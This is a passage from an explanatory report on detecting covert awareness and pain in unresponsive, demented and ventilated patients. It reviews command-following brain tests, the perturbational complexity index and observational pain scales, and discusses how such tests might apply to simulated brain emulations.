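The volunteers in Halder's experiment could move again once the drugs wore off, but a severe brain injury can leave someone unable to move on request for years. An anaesthetist cannot test such a patient by keeping paralysing drugs out of one arm, because the arm would not respond anyway. Since 2006, researchers have instead asked these patients to do a mental task and checked their brain activity for signs that they are following the instruction.

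Doctors use a patient's behaviour to distinguish the vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, from the minimally conscious state. A vegetative patient opens her eyes and has cycles of sleep and waking but shows no sign of awareness. A minimally conscious patient shows some signs, such as following an object with her eyes, and may sometimes obey a command.

### Imagining tennis

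The first patient to pass such a test was a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a head injury. Owen and colleagues scanned her with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and told her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, blood flow rose in different regions for each task, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

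*Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) summarises the larger study that Monti and colleagues published in 2010. Five of 54 patients could do the task. Two of the five were vegetative and three were minimally conscious. One patient also answered yes-or-no questions about their own life by imagining movement for one answer and places for the other.

The tasks are demanding. Rockefeller University's *Many people with severe brain injuries are far more cognitively aware* describes the largest study so far, in which patients heard instructions such as "keep imagining wiggling your toes". They had to keep going for 15 to 30 seconds, rest for as long, and then start again. These long, repeated bouts help to rule out a brief automatic reaction to the words. A brain response to speech is not enough to pass, and *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*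 puts patients who process language without evidence of conscious processing in a separate category.

Researchers can also use EEG to compare the signal after "move your hand" with the signal after "relax", as Claassen and colleagues did in 2019 with patients who had recent brain injuries. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that patients whose signals differed were much more likely to be able to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day one year later. This suggests that the test detects something real, since random false alarms would not predict recovery.

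Most recent estimates are that 15% to 25% of unresponsive patients pass brain-based tests of command following. The literature has 25 names for their condition, including "cognitive motor dissociation". When Schnakers and colleagues surveyed 96 experts, the panel settled on "covert awareness".

### Most patients who could follow commands failed

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected results from 353 adults at six centres, who had fMRI, EEG or both:

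| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Passed a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The first row suggests that about a quarter of patients who seem unable to follow commands can follow them mentally. The 112 patients in the second row had responded to a command or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, yet 69 of them failed the brain tests. With behaviour as the reference standard, the tests had a sensitivity of only 38%. Failing one is therefore weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands, and even weaker evidence that she is unconscious.

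Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. The tasks require memory, attention and persistence over several minutes, while a bedside examiner may need only one squeeze. Patients' alertness also fluctuates, and the centres chose strict analyses to avoid false alarms. Even healthy people sometimes fail. In the centres' earlier trials, each with 5 to 16 volunteers, 70% to 100% passed. Hawkins describes a patient in another study who failed the scan, later recovered enough to communicate, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

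Of the 122 patients who had both fMRI and EEG, 61 (50%) passed at least one test, compared with 42 of the 231 (18%) who had only one. A second test may catch more cases, but it also adds another chance of a false alarm, and the centres that used both may have had different patients. The two methods agreed on who had passed little more often than expected by chance. Their kappa was between 0.02 and 0.04, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two good tests of the same ability should agree far more than that, unless the patients changed a great deal between sessions.

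The pass rate among unresponsive patients also ranged from 2% to 45% across centres. Those who passed tended to be younger and more often had injuries from physical trauma. Since many participants had survived for months and had access to a specialist centre, the 25% figure may not apply to unresponsive patients in general.

### Passing a test without hearing a command

Some EEG analyses detect command following in patients who were given no command. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published analyses on hospital recordings from 974 patients as if the patients had been given commands, so every positive result was false. Seven analyses gave false positives in 0% to 7% of patients, but the other three did so in 14%, 22% and 23%. Claassen's method was among the better ones, with false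 positives in 6.9% of these patients and 3.4% of a new group.

Repeating a test made the problem worse. With one of the three poor analyses, the share of patients who had passed at least once rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

These rates are for the versions that Gorenshtein's team built, which may differ from the originals. The team wrote two versions of one analysis from the same published description. The first passed 26.5% of a set of recordings, and the second passed 96%. Most of the difference came from one choice that the original publication had not stated.

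The result still casts some doubt on the 60 patients who passed in 2024. If none of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands, an analysis with the error rates found for Claassen's method would still pass 8 to 17 of them, and the worst of the ten analyses would pass about 56. The centres used several EEG methods as well as fMRI, so neither figure estimates the real number of errors. Some of the 60 passes are probably false, but a patient's answers to questions about their own life are much harder to dismiss as errors.

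Gorenshtein and colleagues traced the worst analysis's errors to its wrongly treating several measurements from the same command as independent. After they corrected this, the analysis passed only 0.8% of new patients who had received no commands, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting. However, it rarely distinguished imagined left-hand movement from imagined right-hand movement, so a pass may show that someone is engaging with a task but not what she is imagining.

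*Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* describes two adolescent boys with severe brain injuries who only had to listen to a story while researchers looked for signs that their brains were processing its sounds and meaning. The researchers found signs of both. This method avoids most of the demands on attention and memory, but it cannot show that the boys experienced the story. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* instead describes using cameras to look for small facial movements that staff might miss.

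### Measuring an echo

The perturbational complexity index needs no cooperation from the patient. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, describes how to calculate it:

1. A coil against the head delivers a magnetic pulse that activates a patch of cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response, or echo, for about 300 milliseconds. The investigators repeat the pulse 150 times or more and average the responses to reduce background noise.
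3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity arose. It fills in a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse caused a significant response and 0 elsewhere.
4. The computer measures how hard the grid is to compress, using the Lempel-Ziv method described earlier for strings of digits.
5. It adjusts the result for the proportion of 1s in the grid, so that a larger response does not score higher merely because it is larger.

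The score is low when the echo stays near the coil, because the grid is mostly zeros, or when the whole cortex responds in the same way, because the grid is full of repeats. One volunteer, who scored 0.51 while awake, showed both patterns during deep sleep. The same pulse then produced a brief local response, while a stronger pulse set off a large, uniform wave, and both responses scored just over 0.2.

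| State | People | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 6 or more | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked in, communicating only with the eyes | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The locked-in patients are the most useful comparison for an emulation without outputs, because they could barely move but were plainly conscious. They scored as high as healthy people. There were only two of them, but the complexity measure in Halder's study, which used the brain's spontaneous activity, failed in all six awake, paralysed volunteers. Casali argues that averaging the responses to a pulse leaves little room for muscle noise.

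### The cut-off of 0.31

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, looked for a score that would separate conscious from unconscious people. They studied 150 healthy or brain-injured people who could report afterwards whether they had experienced anything. The conscious states included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. A cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states without error.

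Casarotto's team then applied the cut-off to patients who could not communicate. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same cut-off:

| Study | Minimally conscious patients above 0.31 | Vegetative patients above 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Casarotto and colleagues | 36 of 38 (95%) | 9 of 43 (21%) |
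| Sinitsyn and colleagues | 11 of 12 (92%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The index therefore misses far fewer patients with visible signs of awareness than the command tests do. The perfect score among the 150 people is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose the cut-off that best fitted those same people. The Moscow result is a fairer test, but a small one.

No one knows what, if anything, the 13 high-scoring vegetative patients experienced. They may have been conscious, or their scores may have been false positives. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month results for three of their four high-scoring patients. One had become minimally conscious, and the other two had not improved.

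A low score can also mislead, because a pulse aimed at damaged cortex may produce no usable response, as Casali warns. Half of the Moscow patients received the pulse at only one site, and Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated some scores.

Another problem with the cut-off is that the 2016 study counted people as unconscious if they remembered nothing after propofol. Some of Kantonen's volunteers reported dream-like experiences after lighter doses of the drug. If some people in the 2016 study dreamed and then forgot, conscious people can score below 0.31.

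### Is complexity enough?

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raise two objections to using such complexity measures on brain tissue that has no inputs or outputs. First, high complexity may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Second, a threshold from one kind of system may mean nothing in another, just as a temperature of 40°C is a sign of illness in a resting woman but normal in a bird. Recalibrating the threshold would require reports of experience, which isolated tissue cannot give.

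Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini replied that a marker of consciousness need not define it, just as crying is a marker of pain but does not define pain. They added that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals already relies on markers tested in humans. They also argued that isolated brain tissue, unlike AI running on silicon, is made of neurons, so it avoids the worry that consciousness might depend on the material. An emulation also runs on silicon, so this last argument does not cover it.

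A much simpler simulation supports the first objection. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues modelled a human brain as 84 regions, each described by a few equations, and gave it a virtual pulse. When they set the strength of the connections between regions to about 0.55 on the model's scale, the pulse could make activity up to five times as complex. Far from that value, it had little effect. Few people would think that adjusting this one constant made the model conscious. Their index compares activity with and without a pulse, so its values do not correspond to the 0.31 scale, but they show that even a very simple brain model can produce a complex response.

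*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* links low scores to brief silences in the cortex after the pulse, like those of deep sleep, which interrupt the chain of responses. An emulation that left out whatever makes neurons fall silent in this way might score high in every state.

### Testing an emulation

Applying either test to an emulation means extrapolating from patients, but software would remove many of the practical difficulties. For the command test, an investigator could record the simulated neurons directly and, while the emulation's outputs still worked, learn what its activity looked like when it imagined tennis. Gorenshtein's check would also become more precise, because the investigator could run the test without commands on a copy started from the same saved state. If the analysis found command following in that copy too, the investigator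 should distrust the result.

As with commands answered by hand, the emulation would still have to understand the instruction, remember it, pay attention and be willing to comply. Even a perfect recording of its activity would not help if it lost track of the instruction after five seconds. Most of Bodien's visibly responsive patients failed, so an emulation's failure should not be treated as evidence that it is not conscious. An emulated fly or mouse would again need a trained substitute for language.

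The echo test avoids those demands, and a simulated pulse could be exact. An investigator could start two copies from the same state, inject a current into chosen neurons in one of them, and subtract one recording from the other. If the simulation is deterministic, every difference comes from the pulse, so the investigator doesn't need to average 150 repetitions. The investigator could also stimulate every site in turn.

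This precision removes the usual threshold for a significant response, which in patients is set by background noise. Without noise, even a tiny difference is real, and such differences may spread through the whole network. The investigator would have to decide how large a difference counts as a 1 in the grid, and that decision would change the score. So would the choice of whether each row represents a neuron or a patch of cortex.

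To stay closer to the original scale, researchers could calculate what electrodes on a virtual scalp would record and then follow Casali's procedure, including the noise. The measurements would then be comparable, but the cut-off would still come from people with biological brains who could say whether they had been conscious. A fly has no cortex, so even the measurement would need a new design for a fly emulation.

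### Detecting consciousness is not detecting distress

Neither test measures whether an experience is unpleasant. One of Casali's volunteers scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. A nightmare might have scored the same, since the index measures only how varied the brain's response is. Likewise, someone who imagines tennis for 20 seconds on request might be comfortable, bored or in pain.

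Hawkins, who works in palliative care, writes that families ask whether a relative can hear them, feels pain or is suffering. A passed command test answers only the first question well. Cecconi and colleagues point out that suffering may require a sense that the experience is one's own, which a complexity score cannot establish.

Low scores do not rule out distress either. Hawkins cites Panksepp and colleagues, who argue that structures beneath the cortex contribute to emotions and other feelings. Their view is disputed, but if they are right, an index of the cortex's response could miss some distress. Because of such doubts, Hawkins wants doctors to consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those who fail the tests. She accepts that pain relief may conflict with keeping patients alert for rehabilitation.

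An investigator who wants to know about distress has to ask about it. The patient who answered Monti's questions did so without moving. A human emulation with no outputs could in principle do the same, using one kind of imagery for "yes" and another for "no", and the investigator could ask whether it was frightened or wanted the run to stop. Patients who communicate this way tire quickly, lose concentration and can manage little beyond yes or no. An emulation might have the same limits if it reproduced an injured or drowsy brain.

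## Pain scales for people with dementia

A woman with advanced dementia may be clearly conscious but unable to tell anyone that her hip hurts. Her carers need to know whether her experience is unpleasant, which the brain tests for unresponsive patients cannot show. They can instead use an observational pain scale, which gives a score based on her face, voice, posture and movement. Researchers had developed 28 of these scales by 2014.

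### Asking comes first

Pain is an experience, so the person who has it can usually report it best. *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument* (Van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues, 2021) treats self-report as the preferred standard whenever someone can give it. Of the 238 Dutch nursing-home residents with dementia in the study, 197 (83%) could say whether they were in pain.

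Rating the pain was harder. Of the 47 residents who said they were in pain, 20 could not give it a score from 0 to 10. The study's figure of 177 residents able to give a score includes 150 who had only said that they had no pain.

Van der Steen and colleagues cite two studies of severe dementia with apparently conflicting results. In one, 61% of hospital patients could use at least one of three self-report scales. In the other, only 1 of 17 patients could use at least two of three. The second study's stricter requirement may explain part of the gap, so it makes sense to offer someone several kinds of scale before giving up on self-report.

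### Scoring one patient with PAINAD

The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD) is one of the most widely used observational scales. An observer watches the patient for a few minutes and scores five items from 0 to 2. The table shortens the wording of PrescQIPP's *Pain assessment in advanced dementia (PAINAD) scale*, a form for clinicians, and adds scores for an invented patient:

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | Invented patient |
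|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Occasionally laboured | Noisy and laboured | 0 |
| Negative vocalisation | None | Occasional moan or groan | Repeated calling out, loud moaning or crying | 1 |
| Facial expression | Smiling or inexpressive | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing | 1 |
| Body language | Relaxed | Tense, pacing or fidgeting | Rigid, pushing away or striking out | 2 |
| Consolability | No need to console | Voice or touch helps | Nothing helps | 1 |

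A carer is changing a woman's nightdress. The woman breathes normally, moans once, frowns, pushes the carer's hand away and settles when the carer talks to her. She scores 5 out of 10. The usual cut-off is 2, so she counts as being in pain.

A woman with dementia who becomes distressed while being undressed may have a sore shoulder, or she may be frightened because she doesn't recognise the person undressing her. PAINAD can't be used to distinguish pain from fear. A frightened face scores one point and fidgeting scores another, so fear alone can bring her score to the cut-off.

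The scale can also miss pain, because an inexpressive face scores 0, the same as a smile. A patient who is silent, still and blank scores 0 in total, even if she is in pain. Patients on ventilators need other scales, since a machine supports their breathing and a tube prevents them from vocalising.

### Guided movement and long checklists

Many painful joints hurt only when they move, so a carer using the MOBID-2 scale (Mobilization-Observation-Behaviour-Intensity-Dementia-2) guides the patient through five movements. *Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms* describes how nurses do this during morning care. They move the patient's hands, arms and legs, turn her onto each side, and let her sit on the edge of the bed. They rate the pain of each movement from her face, voice and attempts to protect herself.

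In the second part, nurses rate the past week's signs of pain in the head, skin and internal organs. They also give an overall score from 0 to 10, and a score of 3 or more counts as clinically relevant pain. In *Prevalence and persistent prescription of analgesic drugs in persons admitted with dementia*, the staff who knew each resident best filled in the scale.

PAINAD scores also tend to rise with movement. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, studied 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. The share who reached the PAINAD cut-off was 40% at rest and 51% after moving, although only 35 patients had scores after movement. Prompting a response can reveal signs that observation alone would miss, as with commands in the forearm technique.

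PACSLAC, the Pain Assessment Checklist for Seniors with Limited Ability to Communicate, lists 60 possible signs of pain. A longer list is more likely to count unusual behaviour. But *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia*, a 2006 review, notes that no patients took part directly in the studies used to construct it. Caregivers filled it in from memory for 40 people they had looked after. PAINAD's first test was also small, with 19 patients. According to van der Steen and colleagues, PACSLAC's developers recommend comparing a person's scores over time instead of applying one cut-off to everybody.

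### Do the scales measure pain?

Observers usually agree on PAINAD scores. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, reports agreement between raters of 0.79 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But agreement shows only that observers notice the same behaviour. For example, the review found that raters using the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of small facial movements, agreed almost perfectly (0.94), but the correlations used to check whether it measures pain were only 0.12 to 0.46.

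The results against self-report are worse. Van der Steen and colleagues tested PAIC15, a newer scale that draws 15 items from older ones. They compared its scores with three other measures on two visits about two months apart:

| Measure | Correlation with PAIC15, first visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| PAINAD | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A scale for general discomfort | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| The resident's own pain score | 0.09 | 0.06 |

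The scale therefore agreed with PAINAD, another observational scale, but hardly at all with the residents' own reports. At the recommended cut-off for screening, it identified 33 of the 48 residents counted as reporting pain on the first visit (69%), but classed only 73 of the 149 who reported none as pain-free (49%). The agreement with PAINAD is also less impressive than it looks, because the two scales share items and observers completed one straight after the other.

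Some residents may have misunderstood the question or forgotten their pain, but their answers were not random, since pain scores from the two visits correlated at 0.47. A better explanation may be that there was little pain to observe, because the observers usually didn't watch residents during care. Van der Steen and colleagues cite a study in which PAINAD hardly correlated with self-report at rest but had a correlation of about 0.5 during movement. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6)* credits PAINAD with high validity, especially in its agreement with self-report, which may be fair when patients are moving but is too generous when they are at rest.

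Most people with very severe dementia can't supply a self-report to check against. For *The Assessment of Good Practice in Pain Management in Severe Dementia* (Jordan, 2008), a researcher and a nurse observed 79 such residents at rest, during a meal and during care. The researcher then judged who was in pain and looked for the cause in medical notes, conversations with staff and, where necessary, a physical examination:

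| | Judged to be in pain | Judged not to be in pain |
|---|---|---|
| PAINAD above the cut-off | 12 | 26 |
| PAINAD not above the cut-off | 1 | 40 |

PAINAD's sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 61%. Only 13 people were in pain, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 64%. About two-thirds of the people it flagged were not thought to be in pain. Most of these people seemed not to understand what was happening to them, and were frightened, angry or frustrated. In the published version, Jordan, Hughes and colleagues (2011) conclude that PAINAD often detects psychosocial distress instead of pain.

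Many of these 26 false positives for pain were probably in distress. PAINAD may therefore be better at detecting distress than its name suggests, though a painkiller would not help someone who is frightened. Jordan also used DisDAT, which records each person's own signs of distress without assuming that pain is the cause. Agreement between the two researchers who used these tools ranged from fair to worse than chance, so the high figures from other studies may not hold everywhere.

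### Testing a scale with painkillers

In guidance for nurses, HIGN (2020) recommends asking relatives or regular carers whether crying out or restlessness is unusual for the person. If staff suspect pain, they can check whether it is causing the behaviour by trying a suitable painkiller for a limited time and scoring the person's pain before and after. They should also investigate other causes.

In Jordan's study, PAINAD and DisDAT scores both fell after treatment for pain, which fits the idea that pain had caused the behaviour. But the scores might also have fallen because staff paid more attention, or because the residents were having a bad day when the researcher first saw them. A comparison group helps rule out such explanations.

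*Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (Husebo, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known trial, which included 352 agitated residents with moderate to severe dementia in 18 Norwegian nursing homes. The researchers randomly assigned whole units to eight weeks of stepwise pain treatment or to usual care. Most treated residents received paracetamol, and others received an opioid (morphine or a buprenorphine patch) or pregabalin.

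Agitation scores fell by 7 points more in the treated group than in the control group, on a scale from 29 to 203, a reported 17% reduction. Pain scores on MOBID-2 fell by 1.3 points more. Agitation worsened again in the four weeks after treatment stopped, so a lasting effect of staff training is a less likely explanation for the improvement. Only 57% of all residents had clinically relevant pain scores at the start, so some of those treated may have had little pain to relieve.

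The control group did not receive a placebo. Husebo and colleagues tried to keep the assessors and care staff from knowing who was receiving pain treatment, but they acknowledge that full blinding is difficult in a nursing home. In *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, Bonifer reports a different objection, made by the palliative-care doctor Claud Regnard, who warned against giving painkillers too quickly to agitated patients and thought doctors should look for other causes first.

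In a later trial, reported in *Efficacy and Safety of Analgesic Treatment for Depression*, Erdal, Flo and colleagues (2018) gave 162 nursing-home patients with dementia and depression either a painkiller or an identical placebo for 13 weeks. Depression scores improved more on placebo, falling by 3.3 points compared with 0.7 on the painkiller.

The result does not refute Husebo's trial, because Erdal and colleagues selected patients for depression instead of agitation and excluded those with severe pain. The painkillers also failed to reduce pain overall, so the trial could not show how successful pain relief would affect depression. Paracetamol alone did reduce pain between weeks 6 and 13, without improving depression. Still, the improvement on placebo shows how much a behavioural score can change without any active drug.

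Evidence that the scales detect pain relief is mixed. Van der Steen and colleagues cite a small blinded trial of the opioid oxycodone in which four observational scales, including PAINAD, did not distinguish treated patients from controls. The few other studies they found gave better results. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* rates the evidence on PAINAD's response to treatment as inadequate. *Chronic pain in Alzheimer disease and the role of neuroimmune interactions*, a 2026 review, reports that clinical studies on treating pain in this disease are still scarce.

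### Why sedation can look like pain relief

A drowsy patient moans less, frowns less and stops pushing people away, so her PAINAD score can fall from 5 to 0 even if she is in as much pain as before. Opioids both relieve pain and cause drowsiness, so a lower score after an opioid doesn't show whether the patient is in less pain or only drowsier.

Husebo and colleagues considered whether sedation could explain the result. Only about a quarter of treated residents received drugs that the team classed as sedating, and three left the trial because of drowsiness and nausea. The treated group's thinking and daily functioning did not worsen compared with the control group's. These are good reasons to doubt that sedation explains the whole result, although it may have contributed in some residents.

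The results for buprenorphine are harder to interpret. *Long-Term Pain Treatment Did Not Improve Sleep in Nursing Home Patients*, which analysed the same trial as Erdal, found no overall sleep benefit over placebo. In one subgroup analysis, however, patients on buprenorphine slept over an hour longer than before, while those on paracetamol slept about ten minutes less. The paper suggests that the buprenorphine patients benefited, but an opioid could lengthen sleep either by relieving pain at night or by sedating people. Over half of the patients on active buprenorphine withdrew because of side effects.

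Separating pain relief from sedation requires a comparison drug that makes people equally drowsy without relieving pain. A placebo controls for expectations and extra attention, but a sedative could also outperform a placebo by making patients quiet.

### Cameras that score faces

Software can now do part of the observer's job. PainChek, a commercial app, scans a face for three seconds to check for nine movements associated with pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. A person then completes a checklist of the other 33 signs, including sounds, movements and changes in routine.

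Sampson and colleagues found that PainChek scores correlated with PAINAD scores at 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. But at rest, 14% of PainChek ratings indicated at least mild pain, while 40% of patients reached the PAINAD cut-off for pain. Two tools' scores can correlate even if one consistently underestimates pain, so the correlation does not show which tool is right. The study compared PainChek only with other observational scales, not with what patients said.

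In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), two raters assessed 103 American nursing-home residents, one with PainChek and the other with the Abbey Pain Scale, an older observational tool. The raters agreed in 93% of cases with no pain and 69% of cases with mild pain. Two of the five authors work for PainChek's maker. Both tools could score fear as pain, so the raters could agree and both be wrong.

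Nursing homes already use the PainChek app on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* analysed over 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents. There is much less research on alternatives. *Digital Approaches to Pain Assessment Across Older Adults*, a 2026 review, found ten studies of digital tools, seven of which tested PainChek or an earlier version of it. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (2025) found that researchers still relied mostly on human observers.

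Automation can make scoring more consistent, but the software still has to learn which facial movements indicate pain.

### What a scale would need from an emulation

Applying any of these scales to an emulation again requires extrapolating from patients. If a human emulation can speak, investigators should ask whether it is in pain before scoring its behaviour. A scale might help with an emulation that has a working body but no usable language. It would need three things.

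- **A body that can express the state.** On PAINAD, a virtual body that cannot grimace, moan or push anyone away scores 0. This is the score of a comfortable person, so investigators should record "not scorable" instead, as PAIC15 allows for items that an observer cannot see.

- **A baseline for the individual.** Some people frown when they concentrate. Investigators could compare a human emulation with videos of the person whose brain was scanned, or with its own earlier behaviour. Its own behaviour is a poor baseline if it has been distressed since the simulation began.

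- **Observers who know the species.** A nurse who can read a human face may misread an emulated mouse, and a fly has no face to grimace with. Even among people, a scale may not carry over exactly. *Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents* found that PAINAD did not measure pain equivalently in the two groups.

A pain scale gives no information about an emulation that has lost every output. Investigators would have to reconnect a body or find markers in the simulated brain, such as activity that accompanied grimacing and guarding while the body still worked.

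### A simulated-analgesic test

An investigator could borrow the idea of validation by treatment. In this hypothetical test, the suspected distress comes from harmful input to an emulation's virtual body:

1. Choose the markers in advance. During a connected run, check that they rise with harmful input and stay low with harmless input.
2. Check that the simulated painkiller works. A human emulation could say whether a brief, mild stimulus hurts less.
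3. Save the state in which the emulation may be in pain, and start three copies from it.
4. Give one copy no drug, one the painkiller, and one a sedative that does not relieve pain.
5. Play harmless tones to all three and count their responses. Adjust the sedative until that copy responds as often as the copy on the painkiller.
6. Compare the markers.

The responses in step 5 could be button presses or, without a body, brain activity that accompanied button presses in earlier runs. Suppose the results look like this:

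| Copy | Distress markers (0–100) | Responses to 20 tones |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 80 | 19 |
| Painkiller | 30 | 14 |
| Sedative | 65 | 14 |

The painkiller lowered the markers by 50 points, and an equally sedating drug lowered them by 15. If the two effects add, about 35 points of the fall come from something other than sedation. Without the third copy, the investigator would have attributed all 50 points to pain relief.

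Other results would suggest other explanations:

| Painkiller | Sedative | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Markers fall | Markers stay high | The markers depend on something the painkiller affects, probably nociception |
| Markers fall | Markers fall equally | Sedation is enough to explain the fall |
| Markers stay high | Markers fall | The markers may reflect fear or general arousal |
| Markers stay high | Markers stay high | Neither drug affects what drives the markers |

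Because the copies start in the same state, one cannot be having a worse day than another, as can happen among nursing-home residents. In a deterministic simulation, a placebo that changes nothing in the emulation would produce exactly the same run as no drug. A human emulation could still have expectations about the drug, so the investigator should tell all the copies the same thing.

A fall in the markers after a simulated painkiller would not prove that the emulation had felt pain. The inference is stronger for a dementia patient because people who can describe their pain report that painkillers relieve it. In an emulation, the painkiller is code that changes how simulated neurons fire, and it could lower the markers even if the emulation felt nothing. If the code silences the neurons whose activity serves as a marker, that marker must fall whether or not the emulation felt pain. A better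 test would measure an effect further downstream, such as whether the emulation still protects an injured limb.

If the markers did not fall, that would not rule out distress either. The emulation could be terrified without being in pain, like some paralysed surgical patients. It might also lack the parts the drug acts on. The 2024 fly model, for example, has no neuromodulation, so a simulated drug that works through neuromodulation would have no effect.

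Leaving one copy untreated also raises an ethical problem, because that copy may remain in distress. Erdal and colleagues excluded people with severe pain from their placebo trial. An investigator could similarly rule out severe stimuli, keep the runs short and stop as soon as the copies differ clearly. If the markers fall only in the copy given the painkiller, giving the drug in later runs might be a simple precaution. But a drug that suppressed the markers without relieving the distress would make that distress harder to detect.

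## Pain assessment in intubated and paralysed patients

Patients on a ventilator can't moan, so nurses can't listen for moans as they do when using PAINAD on someone with dementia. Bonvecchio, Vailati and colleagues (2024), in *Nociception level index variations in ICU*, cite evidence that over half of intensive-care patients have moderate to severe pain at rest, and that 80% report pain during procedures. For patients on ventilators, staff use two scales that replace the voice item with a score for how the patient tolerates the ventilator.

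### The two intensive-care scales

The Behavioral Pain Scale (BPS) has three items and the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) has four:

| Item | BPS | CPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 relaxed, 2 partly tightened, 3 fully tightened, 4 grimacing | 0 relaxed, 1 tense, 2 grimacing |
| Movement | 1 none, 2 arms partly bent, 3 fully bent with fingers flexed, 4 permanently retracted | 0 none, 1 protective, 2 restless |
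| Muscle tension | Not scored | 0 relaxed, 1 tense, 2 very tense |
| Ventilator | 1 tolerates it, 2 coughs but mostly tolerates it, 3 fights it, 4 staff cannot control ventilation | 0 tolerates it, 1 coughs but tolerates it, 2 fights it |
| Total | 3–12 | 0–8 |

To score muscle tension on the CPOT, the observer bends the patient's arm and feels for resistance. After the breathing tube is removed, the observer scores the patient's voice instead of the ventilator item, from 0 for silence or normal speech to 2 for crying out.

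In *Accuracy of Critical Care Pain Observation Tool and Behavioral Pain Scale*, Severgnini, Pelosi and colleagues (2016) counted a BPS score of 5 or more, or a CPOT score of 3 or more, as at least moderate pain. Some other researchers use a CPOT cut-off of 2. The lowest possible BPS score is 3, which means the observer saw no signs of pain.

*Guidelines for the Prevention and Management of Pain, Agitation/Sedation, Delirium, Immobility* (Devlin, Skrobik and Gélinas, 2018), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, advises staff to ask the patient first. If the patient cannot answer, BPS and CPOT are the best-supported scales, provided that "behaviors are observable". Gélinas developed CPOT, though the guideline panel had a formal policy on conflicts of interest. *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Aldrich, Balas and Lewis, 2025) added five statements on anxiety, sedation,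 delirium, mobility and sleep, but none on pain assessment, so the 2018 advice still applies.

### Painful and harmless procedures

Researchers often test a scale by scoring the same patient during a painful procedure and a harmless one. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults* (Gélinas, Bérubé and colleagues, 2021) tested an adapted CPOT this way in 226 patients. The median score rose from 0 to 3 when staff turned patients in bed, but stayed at 0 while a blood-pressure cuff inflated or someone touched the patient's forearm. The raters could see which procedure was under way, so their expectations may have widened the gap.

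Patients can be in pain during a harmless procedure too. Of those who could answer, 44% reported pain while someone touched their forearm, and 48% had reported it just beforehand. Most of this pain was probably there already, from injuries or treatment. The scale is better at detecting the extra pain caused by turning a patient than this background pain. Similarly, Severgnini's team found that the original CPOT detected only 25% of cases of self-reported pain before nursing care began.

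During nursing care, Severgnini and colleagues compared both scales with the ratings of conscious patients on ventilators. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| Scale | Observations with pain that it caught | Observations without pain that it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| BPS | 32 of 51 (63%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| CPOT | 39 of 51 (76%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Both combined | 41 of 51 (80%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |

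Severgnini's team suggests using the scales together, but the combination detected only two more painful observations than CPOT alone. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients* reports that CPOT's sensitivity ranges from 67% to 93% across adult studies, and its specificity from 46% to 90%.

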